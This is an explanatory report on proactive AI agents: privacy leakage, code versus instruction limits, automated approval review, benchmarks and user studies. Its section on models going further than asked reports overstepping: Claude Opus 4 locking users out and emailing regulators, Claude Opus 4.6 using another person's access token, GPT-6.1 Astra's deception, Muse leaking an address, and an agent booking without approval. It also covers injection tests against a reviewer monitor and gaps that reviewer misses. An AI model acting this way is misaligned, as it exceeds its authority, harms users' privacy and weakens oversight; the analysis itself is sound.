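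An agent can infer more when it can read more sources. The developer Simon Willison lists Calendar, Drive, Docs, YouTube and Google Maps among the apps that Google's agent Gemini Spark connects to. A calendar entry labeled only "appointment, 3 p.m." reveals little by itself, but an agent that also sees a map search for a fertility clinic could infer what the appointment is for.

An agent may also remember what it has read after the user withdraws permission to read it, and a dot begins with whatever ChatGPT already remembers about the user. According to OpenAI's page on app permissions, these permissions are separate from the controls for memory, data retention and model training. Changing a permission doesn't disconnect the app or revoke the access the user granted in the connected service. Restrictions on what ChatGPT does directly in an app also don't necessarily apply to data it has already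 copied from there. If Ines sets her client mailbox to "always ask" in June, a note from May about the editor's illness could still be in the agent's memory.

Reading can also send information out. A web search sends the query to the search engine's operator, though a builder might well class it as a read action because it changes nothing in the user's accounts. If the agent tries to find out why the publisher hasn't paid by searching for the publisher's name with "insolvency" and "unpaid illustrators," it reveals something about both Ines and her client to an outside company. Opening a web page can do the same, because the address may contain information. This can happen by accident, or an attacker could exploit it.

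One remedy is to split the work between two runs. The first reads the mail and writes a question without names, such as "How long do publishers usually take to pay?" The second has web access but can't see the mail. Ordinary code, or Ines herself, can check the question as it passes between them. The answer will be less useful if the name mattered.

An agent can also read something legitimately and later tell the wrong person. TechSpot reports that Meta's Muse gave a user's home address, without permission, to someone on Facebook Marketplace and invited that person over. A seller's agent may need to know the address to arrange a pickup. The mistake was disclosing it, which can't be undone.

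Researchers had measured this kind of mistake before such products went on sale. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), Shao, Li and colleagues gave language models records of an agent's work that contained private details about people, and had them carry out the last step, such as writing an email. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did much better when asked directly whether sharing the same details was acceptable. Both models are now old and newer ones may well leak less, but the gap between answers and actions is a reason to test what an agent sends as well as how it answers questions about privacy.

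A January 2026 report by the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, lists several risks of AI agents, including defining purposes too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks and processing more personal information than a task requires. Both are difficult to avoid in a proactive agent. Under data protection law, an organization should generally know why it needs personal data before collecting it, but an agent told to "see whether anything needs attention" has to read the data to find out what it needs. A builder can still narrow the search, for example to mail from clients in the last ninety days, and have the agent keep notes on jobs and deadlines but not on people's health.

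### Limits in code and limits in words

Software enforces a limit when the program around the model blocks forbidden requests regardless of what the model writes. A limit written only in the model's instructions depends on the model interpreting it correctly, retaining it and applying it.

Claude Code offers both kinds. In *Claude Code rules, hooks and skills, and how I set mine up*, Leth (2026) describes "rules" as plain English that the model reads, and "hooks" as code that can run before or after each use of a tool. Leth points out that the model may not follow a rule, and that a hook may go off during work the developer wanted done. Ines could have a hook that blocks email to any address outside her client list. It would work every time, so it would also block a reply to a new client offering a large commission. The instruction "don't send anything that would embarrass me" would let the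 agent send that reply, but no one can write it as a hook.

The read-only limit on a dot's background research doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, because the research has no tool for sending a message. A Custom Rule about when a dot may contact "clients" would still require judgment about, for example, whether a former client counts. The approval requirement for purchases also depends on the agent recognizing a purchase. A free trial that turns into a subscription after a month may not look like a purchase on the day the agent signs up.

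Other products set the software limits in different places. Nous Research's documentation for its Hermes agent describes "bots" that each have their own settings, memory, credentials and chat history. Ines could give a bookkeeping bot access to her accounts and keep a research bot away from them. But Hermes bots can message each other, so the research bot could still ask the bookkeeping bot what the publisher owes, and the bookkeeping bot would have to decide how much to tell it.

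With Claude Code's scheduled tasks, the developer sets limits for each task. A task that updates documentation doesn't need access to the payment system, so the developer can withhold it. But within the repositories it can reach, the task acts as the developer, so the developer has to state in the prompt what it should leave alone.

OpenAI's approach has an advantage for an agent that finds its own work, because it limits the agent's tools most when nobody has asked for anything. Hermes and Claude Code suit work that the user can divide up in advance. A cautious builder could combine all of these methods.

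### Models that went further than anyone asked

It matters which limits are in code partly because models don't reliably stay within their instructions. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes what it calls "high-agency behavior." Testers put the model in invented scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line and told it something like "take initiative." It frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of their systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. In one scenario, it was working for a drug company, found evidence of falsified clinical trials, and wrote to US regulators on its own.

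These tests used scenarios designed to provoke a reaction, and the model is long out of date, but the instruction to take initiative is still relevant. Anyone who builds a proactive agent has to give it some form of that instruction, or it will never find the invoice. The builder probably has overdue bills in mind, but the instruction also covers a suspicious-looking payment in the accounts, which the agent may have misunderstood.

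Later cases are less dramatic and probably more typical. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic describes asking the model to tag someone on a proposed code change when the model wasn't logged in to GitHub. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched the computer, found an access token that it knew belonged to another person, and used it. The model was only trying to finish an ordinary task. A sentence in its instructions might have prevented this, and making the token inaccessible to it certainly would have.

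Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to the Wall Street Journal, the tests had shown more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told reporters the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this persistence against unauthorized actions. The day after the Reuters report, OpenAI presented dots, which ran on the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

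Persistence is a large part of what people want from an agent that works overnight. If a website times out, the agent should try again or look for the information elsewhere. If the website asks for a password it doesn't have, the agent should stop. A model trained to finish its tasks can treat both as the same kind of obstacle, so training it to keep trying after a timeout may also make it less likely to stop when it needs a password.

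### The case against constant approval

Many developers complain that having the user approve everything that matters defeats the purpose of an agent, and the complaint is stronger when the agent starts its own work. Suppose Ines's agent works at night and she answers its questions at breakfast. A job with three approvals, each depending on the one before, takes three nights, although the work itself may take ten minutes. A builder can reduce the delay by having the agent prepare as much as possible before asking for everything at once, but some steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

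Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that frequent approval requests also make agents less safe. They work at OpenAI on Codex, a coding agent that by default runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit certain files and run commands. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox. Some users got tired of the requests and switched to a mode without enforced limits. Others approved commands they didn't fully understand. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written exceptions that allowed any command beginning with "python," which lets an agent do nearly anything because it can run any Python code it writes.

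As an alternative, Trębacz and colleagues have a second agent review the requests. It considers what the user wanted, the surrounding context, the security policy and the likely effect, then approves or denies the action and gives a reason. They separated the two roles because an agent working on a task is under pressure to treat approval as another obstacle. If the reviewer keeps refusing, the program stops the run.

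In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, the agent took 9,280 inside the sandbox, where it needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests, which would take four hours at twenty seconds each.

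The reviewer makes mistakes. Real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so Trębacz and colleagues also tested it on artificial cases. It blocked 99.3% of those in which planted text led the agent to run hostile code, reveal secrets or upload data. It blocked only 90.3% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent itself goes too far, for instance by weakening a security setting or permanently deleting something. If real cases resemble the artificial ones, roughly one overeager action in ten would get through. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of reviewer ever to provide a guarantee. The reviewer also checks only what crosses the sandbox boundary, so it would miss harm done inside the sandbox or a harmful plan behind a harmless-looking request.

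The reviewer allows some risky actions because the user explicitly asked for them, and it can catch others because they go beyond the request. A coding agent usually has a developer's request to compare against, but a proactive agent may not. If Ines's agent decides on its own to cancel an insurance policy, the reviewer may have only the instruction "keep my finances tidy," which could justify the cancellation as easily as rule it out. An automatic reviewer is therefore most useful for actions that Ines has delegated in specific terms, such as sending invoices under €500 to clients who have paid before. The agent should ask her before making a cancellation that nobody mentioned, even if it has to wait until morning.

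## Testing a proactive agent in simulation

Most tests of AI agents begin by giving the agent a task. A coding benchmark (a fixed set of test cases and scoring rules), for example, supplies a bug report and checks whether the agent's repair works. Ines's assistant could do well on such tests and still be bad at the job she wants it for, because nobody will tell it that an invoice is missing. It has to notice that itself from thousands of emails. It also has to leave her alone on most days, when no invoice is missing.

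A test for a proactive agent therefore has to hide the task from the agent, and some cases shouldn't contain a task at all. The testers also have to know when help would have been welcome, which is much harder to establish than whether a program runs. Most researchers handle this by inventing the user, the mailbox and the user's needs, so that they know the right answers in advance.

### Counting silence as well as speech

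Over ten days, the agent from the earlier example, which judges 100 moments a day and is right about 90% of them, would make these decisions:

| | User needs help | User doesn't need help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent speaks | 45 correct offers | 95 false alarms |
| Agent stays silent | 5 missed opportunities | 855 correct silences |

Precision is the share of the agent's offers that are correct, here 32%. Recall is another name for sensitivity, here 90%. "False-alarm rate" can mean either the share of offers that are unwanted (68% here) or the share of quiet moments that the agent interrupts (10%), so it's worth checking which one an author means.

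Testers usually want a single number as well. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor choice, because this agent gets 90% and an agent that never speaks gets 95%. The F1 score combines precision and recall instead:

F1 = 2 × correct offers / (2 × correct offers + false alarms + missed opportunities)

This agent's F1 is 90/190, or 47%, and an agent that never speaks gets zero. But correct silences don't appear in the formula, so the score depends heavily on how many quiet moments the testers include. An agent that spoke at every moment would score 9.5% on these ten days, but 66.7% on a sample in which half the moments called for help.

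### Recognizing the moment

Lu and colleagues released ProactiveBench in 2024, and researchers still use it, for example in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026). The agent reads a record of what a user is doing and either proposes a task or stays quiet. A second model, trained on people's decisions to accept or reject proposals, scores the agent. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ProactiveBench contains 6,790 events and that the best F1 on it is 66.47%, from a model trained on the task. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that everything in ProactiveBench happens in text descriptions. Neither the user nor the agent operates any software, so the test can't show whether the agent could do what it proposes.

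ProAgentBench uses recordings of real work. Software took a screenshot every second while the participants, mostly students, used their own computers. The recordings cover more than 500 hours and 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved a language model. The agent sees five minutes of activity and predicts whether the user is about to turn to an AI system for help.

Judging from the reported precision, recall and accuracy, about half of the test moments called for help. An agent that always interrupted would therefore have an F1 of 66.7%, and 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt scored between 65% and 72%. DeepSeek V3.2, which had the best accuracy at 64.4%, offered help in 81% of the moments that called for it but would also have interrupted in about 52% of those that didn't. If only 5% of moments called for help and those rates held, about one offer in 13 would be correct.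 The share of correct offers would probably be somewhat higher in real use, because the testers deliberately picked moments without a need that resembled the moments with one.

Training on 741 real examples raised the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 57.3% to 74.0%. The same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62.1%.

The answer key is still imperfect because it labels a moment as calling for help based on whether the user went to an AI system. It therefore misses users who would have welcomed help but didn't think to ask, and it includes users who asked but might have resented an unprompted offer.

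### Finding the work and doing it

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROBE, which tests whether an agent can find a problem that nobody has pointed out. Each of its 1,000 cases contains about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents belonging to a fictional employee, totaling roughly 108,000 tokens. A few of these items show that something, such as missing documentation, is holding up the employee's work. The agent has to find those items, describe the problem, and choose the one action out of about 25 that solves it. The correct action might be to remind the colleague responsible for the documentation rather than complain to management.

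GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on PROBE, with 40%. The score is an average that includes half credit for partly correct answers, so it isn't the share of cases they solved. Three people averaged 67% on a version cut down to about 1,000 tokens. Both models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. PROBE can't detect an agent that speaks up too often, because every case contains a problem.

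*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz et al., 2026) tests whether agents can both find work and do it. It simulates six months at a company and includes 120 tasks, spread over 94 workdays of 44 employees. The agent reads one employee's mail, chats, calendar and files and lists what that person still has to do. A new run then attempts each real task on the list. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, scores the results by comparing the mailboxes, documents and business records with the correct outcome.

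Chen and colleagues tested 17 models in the same agent. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an overall score of 0.698 out of 1. It found 94.7% of the tasks with a precision of 90.5%. Weak models lost most of their points by missing tasks, while strong models lost most of theirs by making mistakes while doing them. GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of the tasks, more than any other model, but scored only 0.541 because it stopped to ask or reported that it was stuck in 41% of its attempts.

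False alarms don't lower the overall score. Grok 4.7 ranked fourth, with 0.635, even though it mistook an average of 68 already-answered requests per run for open ones. The testers had it carry out only the real tasks, so they didn't see what would have happened if it had answered those requests again. For someone choosing a model for an office, Grok 4.7's precision of 60.5% is a better first check than its rank.

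Most of the false alarms were errors of fact. Of the 1,663 raised across all the models, 60% concerned requests that somebody had already answered and 28% concerned work that was a colleague's job. An agent could avoid many of these by reading more carefully, without knowing how its user feels about interruptions.

### Tests in which the user responds

In PARE-Bench, Nathani and colleagues have a second language model play a phone user. The simulated user moves from screen to screen toward a goal hidden from the assistant. The assistant watches, looks things up, and either waits or proposes an action, which it can carry out only if the user accepts. For example, if it sees a half-finished shopping list and a roommate's message about running out of soap, it might offer to add soap to the list.

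Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet both succeeded in about 42% of attempts at the 143 tasks. Claude proposed something on 12.8% of its turns, and the user accepted 78.2% of its proposals. Gemini needed to make proposals more often (19.1% of turns), and the user accepted a smaller share of them (67.1%). Neither model was reliable across repeated attempts. In four attempts at each task, Claude succeeded at least once on 60.8% of the tasks but all four times on only 18.2%.

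Sometimes the simulated user reads the relevant message before accepting or refusing a proposal. Nathani and colleagues take this as a sign that the proposal came too early. It happened with 18% of Claude's proposals and 75% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

*Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask questions whose answers will matter only later. Its benchmark, ATRBench, has 20 simulated users with 284 unspoken preferences in total. The agent first works through ordinary sessions with the user present, then makes decisions alone. One user, for example, avoids crowded or loud events but never mentions it. If the agent doesn't ask while helping with a related errand, it may later accept an invitation to a crowded event while the user is away.

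Revealing the relevant preference raised the share of correct decisions by 62 to 77 percentage points across the eight models tested. Encouraging the agents to ask recovered at most 15.5% of that gain. The gain from revealing the preference is large partly because Wu and colleagues kept only cases in which a trial agent chose correctly with the preference and wrongly without it. The result is good evidence that agents fail to ask, but it can't show how often this would matter in ordinary use.

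*π-Bench* (2026) measures how much initiative an agent takes within a task the user has requested. Its 100 sessions, 20 for each of five invented users, usually begin with a vague request. Each session has hidden needs, such as a file format the user settled on weeks before. The proactivity score is the share of these needs that the agent meets without help or asks about before the user has to explain them. A separate score measures how completely the agent does the task. GPT-5.4 averaged 67.0% for proactivity and 65.6% for completeness, but on the tasks of one user, a researcher, it scored 46.0% and 66.4%. The scores can differ because the simulated user eventually supplies whatever the agent failed to find out.

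VibeLifeBench, by Xiaohongshu's Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, simulates weeks in which the outside world changes. Oh and colleagues say it tests whether agents notice events such as flight delays and update their users' plans, and whether they do only what the user has authorized.

### When people judge the silence

In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 people judged 8,000 responses from ten models. The agent sees a series of events up to a certain point, can search the user's files and databases, and then either acts or does nothing. The judges could accept doing nothing as the right response.

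Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.9% of its responses acceptable, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 69.8%. Both did nothing in about 30% of cases. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro did nothing in only 4% of cases, and 55.8% of its responses were acceptable. At the 623 moments that both Gemini models faced, the older one intervened 29 percentage points more often. This raised its acceptable interventions by 6 points but lowered its acceptable silences by 21 points.

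A low rate of missed opportunities can be misleading. Qwen 3.8 27B never missed an opportunity by staying silent, but it almost always responded, and only 55.1% of its responses were acceptable.

Of the responses the judges rejected, 61.2% came too early or went too far. In one family scenario, the user had authorized a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers." Qwen 3.8 27B sent exactly that, and the judge accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the judge marked the message as excessive. In many other settings, the extra details would have improved the message.

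### Proactivity-Gym

Proactivity-Gym, by Oh and colleagues, separates three abilities that other tests tend to combine: doing useful work, choosing the right time for it, and going as far as the particular user wants. It has ten scenarios from areas such as research, travel and health, each covering 7 to 10 simulated days and 10 to 19 tasks. The agent's actions on one day can change what it faces on later days. Some opportunities to act are out of date or already resolved, and in those cases the agent should do nothing.

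Every scenario comes with three users. The Reviewer wants to approve changes, the Planner lets the agent prepare things within a task, and the Operator hands over specified actions entirely. Fixed code determines whether the user grants a request, and a language model only words the reply, so an agent can't get permission just by being persuasive.

Oh and colleagues tested nine models in up to three harnesses (the programs around the model), which made 23 combinations. Each combination went through every scenario three times with every user, for 90 runs in all. They scored the runs on four measures:

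- *Task capability*, from 0 to 100, combines checks by ordinary code with marks from two judge models.
- *Timing* comes from one dilemma in each scenario, in which two tasks compete for limited time or resources and only one of them can wait. The agent gets credit only if it attends to the urgent task and explicitly postpones the other.
- *Depth agreement* is the share of tasks on which the agent goes as far as this user wants and no further.
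- *Judged trust*, from 1 to 5, is the judge models' estimate of how much the user would trust the agent.

Averaged over two harnesses, Claude Opus 5 scored 65.1 on task capability, 51.7% on timing and 52.4% on depth. No other model averaged even 20% on timing. The table shows some of the individual combinations:

| Model and harness | Task capability | Timing | Depth agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
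| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62.2% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 62.7 | 41.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw | 57.4 | 25.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 50.0 | 10.0% | 51.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B in Codex | 14.4 | 0.6% | 44.0% |

Changing the harness moved Opus 5's timing score by 21 points, more than the difference between most pairs of models. A builder who picks a model by its score in somebody else's harness may get quite different behavior in their own.

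Agents could score low on timing even when they chose the right task. Across all combinations, they attended to the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 11% of the time. An agent that does the urgent task without mentioning the other gets no credit, whether it forgot the other task or meant to return to it, although the difference matters a lot to the user.

Depth agreement varied little between agents. Qwen 3.5 2B, which could do hardly any of the work, came within about ten points of Opus 5, probably because an agent that mostly makes suggestions is right whenever the user wants a suggestion. When the user had handed over an action completely, the agents made no valid attempt at it in 77% of cases, and even Opus 5 made none in 46%.

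That looks like the opposite of HALO, where agents usually erred by doing too much. The two findings may be compatible, since most interventions in HALO were reminders and the most common error was giving them too early. Current agents seem too quick to speak up and too slow to finish what the user has delegated. GPT-6.1 Sol's tendency to stop and ask in the AutoBuddy tests also fits this pattern, but confirming it would require testing both behaviors in a single test.

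Task capability correlated only weakly with timing (0.31) and depth agreement (0.34), where 1 is a perfect correlation. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length raised its capability from 50 to 59 but its depth agreement only from 51% to 54%. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily respect the user's limits better.

### One test case, step by step

In the Monitor Purchase scenario, a user, Jordan, asks on Monday evening whether a monitor really costs £150. Jordan's records show it would also need a £10 cable to connect to the laptop. The agent should answer the question, explain the complete setup, and arrange to check the stock the next day if Jordan still wants the monitor.

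On Tuesday morning Jordan has 20 minutes on the phone. Reviewing the purchase takes 10 minutes and discussing a warranty takes 20, so there isn't time for both. Orders close at noon, but Jordan can add the warranty within 30 days. Suppose the agent confirms that the monitor is in stock, orders it with the cable for £160, and says it will come back to the warranty on Sunday.

Task capability is the average of up to five marks between 0 and 1. The marks below are invented:

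| Component | Basis for the mark | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The agent read three of the four records it needed | 0.75 |
| Outputs | It placed the order | 1 |
| Constraints | It gave the correct total | 1 |
| Semantics | Correctness 1, support from the records 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Completion | Completeness 0.6, quality of the result 0.8 | 0.7 |

The average is 0.87. The agent also gets full credit for timing, because it dealt with the purchase and explicitly put off the warranty. If it hadn't mentioned the warranty, its timing score for the whole run would be zero.

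The depth mark depends on which Jordan the agent is working for. The Operator has already permitted this £160 purchase, so the agent gets the mark. The Reviewer and the Planner both require approval before a purchase, so the agent gets no depth mark when working for either of them. Its task capability is 0.87 in all three cases, since the judges ignore permission when they assess the work.

Depth agreement weights all tasks equally, so in a run with 12 tasks, buying a monitor without permission lowers the score by about 8 percentage points, the same as asking the Operator an unnecessary question. Few users would consider those errors equally bad. Someone approving an agent that can spend money should count unauthorized actions separately.

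Later tasks depend on earlier ones. On Friday, Jordan's photos of the delivery show that the shop has sent the wrong cable, and the agent should prepare a replacement request. If the agent never ordered the monitor, there is no delivery, and the scorers leave the task out. A more capable agent may therefore face tasks that a weaker one never reaches.

### How much to trust the scores

Changing the simulated user can affect results as much as changing the agent. Nathani and colleagues repeated 50 of their tasks with different models playing the user. Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded in 45.5% of attempts when GPT-5-mini was the user and 26.0% when another copy of Claude was, mainly because the Claude user rejected far more proposals. They report that the ranking of the agents stayed the same. The same agent did have the highest acceptance rate with each user, but the ranking by success changed.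 With a small Qwen model as the user, Gemini 3 Flash beat Claude by 44.5% to 36.5%.

Simulated users also differ from real ones in when they ask for help. ProAgentBench compared when people turned to AI systems with when a language model, given the same candidate moments, chose to do so. People asked in bursts separated by long gaps, while the model spread its requests much more evenly. An agent that learned its timing from simulated users might therefore misjudge when real users are open to an offer of help.

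The needs are artificial too. A test author who writes a need into a scenario also writes the clues, so there is always enough evidence to find it. In real life, the publisher may have agreed over lunch to delay Ines's invoice and left no record. Language models wrote most of the PROBE and HALO cases, and human reviewers sent 111 of HALO's 400 scenarios back for revision. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their mix of needs doesn't show how often such needs arise in everyday life.

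Model judges add their own errors. In Proactivity-Gym, one judge marked the agent as having attended to the urgent task in 31% of runs and the other in 57%. They agreed on the full timing score in 90% of runs, but because both rarely gave credit, they would have agreed in about 82% by chance. They ranked the 23 combinations in much the same order, so the rankings are more reliable than the scores. The timing scores also come from only ten dilemmas, which each combination faced nine times.

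Using human judges doesn't remove the problem. One person judged all the responses to each HALO scenario, and the judges had broadly similar backgrounds. Another person might well have welcomed some of the reminders the judges rejected as premature.

It makes little sense to compare scores across benchmarks, because the testers reward different behavior:

| Benchmark | Best score | Can doing nothing be right? | What the agent earns by asking the user |
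|---|---|---|---|
| PROBE | 40%, average mark | No | It can't ask |
| ProAgentBench | 78.5%, F1 after training | Yes, about half the time | It can't ask |
| PARE-Bench | 42.1%, tasks completed | On many turns | It must ask before acting |
| π-Bench | 67.0%, proactivity | Rarely, since most sessions start with a request | Full credit, if the question concerns a hidden need |
| Proactivity-Gym | 65.1, task capability | Sometimes | Depends on the user's preference |
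| HALO | 72.9%, acceptable responses | Yes | Depends on the human judge |
| AutoBuddy | 0.698, work found and done | No, though it should ignore finished requests | Usually little or nothing |

A cautious agent could do well on π-Bench and badly on the AutoBuddy tests. The models have improved, but the rise from 40% in 2025 to about 70% in late 2026 does not measure that improvement.

A builder can get more relevant numbers by replaying old events. Ines could take last March's mail, mark what she would have wanted to hear about, and run the assistant on every day of the month, including days when nothing happened. She should use a copy of her accounts that can't send anything. She should also repeat the replay several times, since PARE-Bench shows how much repeated attempts can differ. Counting correct offers, false alarms and unauthorized actions per week would be more useful to her than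 an F1 score. She still wouldn't learn how she would react to a reminder while drawing.

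## Trying a proactive agent with people

Replaying old mail shows what an agent would have sent, but not how its user would have reacted. Researchers have studied people's reactions in controlled experiments and in ordinary work, and by asking people to judge written scenarios. Most of the studies in which people used an assistant were of programmers, partly because a code editor gives the assistant access to nearly everything the programmer is working on.

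### Programmers in controlled experiments

In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students program in Python for two 20-minute sessions, one with an ordinary chat assistant and one with an assistant that also offered suggestions unasked. The proactive assistant usually waited until the student had stopped typing for a few seconds, left at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and offered help immediately if the student ran a program that failed.

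Three groups each tried a different version. The basic version showed up to three suggestions at a time. Another could also preview a suggestion inside the student's code. The persistent version waited 5 seconds instead of 20 and showed five suggestions.

| Version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 18% | 90% |
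| With previews | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent | 11.6% | 47% |

The persistent version helped students about as much as the one with previews, but far fewer of them wanted it. Students called it "distracting" and "annoying," problems a team would have missed if it had measured only finished work.

The comparison is flawed, however, because the proactive assistants could see the student's code and the ordinary chat assistant couldn't. Students had to copy their code into the chat to ask about it, and at least one preferred the proactive assistant because it "had more context." Some of the 12 to 18% difference may come from better access to the code rather than from proactivity. A fairer baseline would be a chat assistant that sees the same files but responds only when asked.

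In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 programmers try three versions of an assistant in a laboratory. The first mostly waited for requests, while the second stepped in unasked. The third also stepped in unasked, but it used its own cursor to show where it was working and could converse beside the relevant lines of code. Participants rated their disruptiveness at 1.56, 4.61 and 3.78, respectively, on a seven-point scale. The visible cursor may have helped, but with 18 people the drop from 4.61 to 3.78 could easily be chance.

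Participants felt more efficient with the versions that stepped in. They spent less time on each response, about 19 seconds instead of 34, but took about as long to finish the tasks.

The assistants stepped in 398 times. Participants used 53% of these interventions, ignored or didn't notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive, meaning they stopped to look and then dismissed or undid what the assistant had done. Interventions worked best after a programmer had changed several lines (73% used) or run the program (67%). Debugging accounted for about 26% of all interactions but only 7% of disruptions, since someone whose program has just failed is usually looking for help.

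A pause alone seems to be weak evidence that someone is free. Pu and colleagues had their agent step in when the programmer was idle, expecting a long pause to mean that the programmer had attention to spare. This worked badly, and participants said they were usually thinking hard during those pauses. Chen and colleagues also used pauses as a cue, but most of their students liked the result, perhaps because the suggestions arrived as one-line summaries that were easy to ignore.

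### Assistants in ordinary work

Laboratory participants work on tasks they don't care about and go home after an hour or two. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, instead added a proactive assistant to a commercial code editor made by JetBrains, where two of them work. Fifteen professional developers used it on their own projects for five days. It offered to improve their code at three moments:

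| Moment | Offers | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer committed a change | 155 | 52% | Not stated |
| After the developer gave the editor's AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% |

The result fits the older research on breakpoints, since a commit marks the end of a piece of work. But more than timing differed, because a developer who has just rejected the AI's edit has seen it get something wrong and may not want another suggestion from it, whatever the timing. One participant said these offers felt "like advertisement."

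Developers may also open an offer without benefiting from it. Only 27% considered the suggestions reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them, although 66% thought the assistant helped them finish faster. Kuo and colleagues couldn't check whether it did, because they collected no code to protect developers' privacy.

People used the assistant on 18 computers on the first day and 8 on the fifth. Kuo and colleagues point out that the share of offers opened stayed stable, and take this as a sign that the assistant remained useful after the novelty wore off. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who tire of an assistant stop using it and no longer count toward the share. Some of those who stopped may only have been busy. Eight participants carried on after the required five days, so the safest conclusion is that some developers wanted to keep the assistant.

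In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) studied a much smaller kind of unrequested help, the completions a code editor shows while someone types. Nine developers from one university laboratory used their tool over two months. At first it made a suggestion after every keystroke, and the developers accepted 4.9% of its suggestions. Then it waited for a fixed pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, depending on the day, and acceptance rose to 15.4%. Finally it adjusted the pause every minute based on how many suggestions the developer had just accepted, and acceptance reached 18.6%.

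Most of the improvement therefore came from waiting about a second, which requires no learning. The evidence for the learned delay is thin. Al Awad and colleagues describe one session with it in which a developer accepted 74 of the tool's 266 suggestions. If we leave that session out of the 1,032 suggestions made with learned delays, the acceptance rate is 15.4%, the same as with the fixed delay. The phases also ran one after another, so the developers had more practice with the tool by the last one.

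There is less evidence from outside programming. *ProAgent* (2025) describes a system that generated help from sensor recordings of 20 people's daily lives. When the same people were asked about that help, 85% of their feedback was positive. They preferred concrete suggestions, such as what to eat, to general questions. But 90% had never used a proactive assistant, and judging a suggestion afterward is easier than receiving it in the middle of a conversation.

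### Help that can wait until the night

Written scenarios let researchers hold everything constant except the feature they are studying, but participants have to guess how they would react. Oh and colleagues gave 14 scenarios to 30 people who use language models at least four days a week, most of them graduate students.

In three of these, the agent could help immediately, but only by using up something the user needed for a current task, such as computing time or an AI allowance. In one, the user is finishing a job application that needs 8 points of the day's AI allowance. If the agent writes up a work history for the next application now, only 4 points will be left. Participants accepted correct help of this kind in 26.7% of cases. When the agent worked overnight and the result contained errors, they accepted it in 97.8% of cases.

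Those two figures are not directly comparable. People who rejected the overnight work with errors would have had to prepare the material themselves, and most people would rather correct a draft than start from nothing. A closer comparison is between the same correct help offered immediately and overnight. Acceptance was 67.7 percentage points higher for the overnight help, at about 94%. That is still a very large effect, but the scenarios made it likely, since accepting immediate help meant harming the task at hand.

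Even when immediate help did no such harm and took only ten minutes to review, participants preferred the overnight version 64.4% of the time. Builders can easily make an agent more welcome by having it wait, because most agents can hold their results until morning.

### How trust falls and recovers

Oh and colleagues also had participants read logs of an agent's work over a simulated week and rate their trust in it from 1 to 5 after the second, fourth and seventh days. In one log, the user is taking a language class and tells the agent to always ask before booking a review session. The agent asks on day 2, but on day 4 it books a session and sets a reminder without asking, then reports what it has done. The time is free and the details are correct, so its only error is acting without the user's approval.

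Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, and rose by 1.27 when it went back to respecting them. In the sequence where an agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants found the final action appropriate, rating it 4.71, but they no longer assumed that the agent's next action would be like it.

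People tolerate an agent that asks for approval they have already given more readily than one that acts without approval. Oh and colleagues had participants choose between an agent that completed the work but ignored the user's wishes about approval and one that followed those wishes but left something out. When the user required approval, 68.3% chose the agent that asked, despite its incomplete work. When the user had delegated the task entirely, only 15% chose the incomplete work, and the rest accepted the unnecessary questions. An agent that isn't sure whether it has permission should therefore ask, at least until it has asked so often that the user stops reading the questions.

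Language models that judge agents seem much less sensitive to this. In Proactivity-Gym, the judge models' trust ratings correlated much more strongly with the quality of the work (0.70) than with whether the agent had gone as far as the user wanted (0.23). Claude Opus 5 scored about 4.6 out of 5 for competence and about 4.7 for being understandable, but went to the right depth only about half the time.

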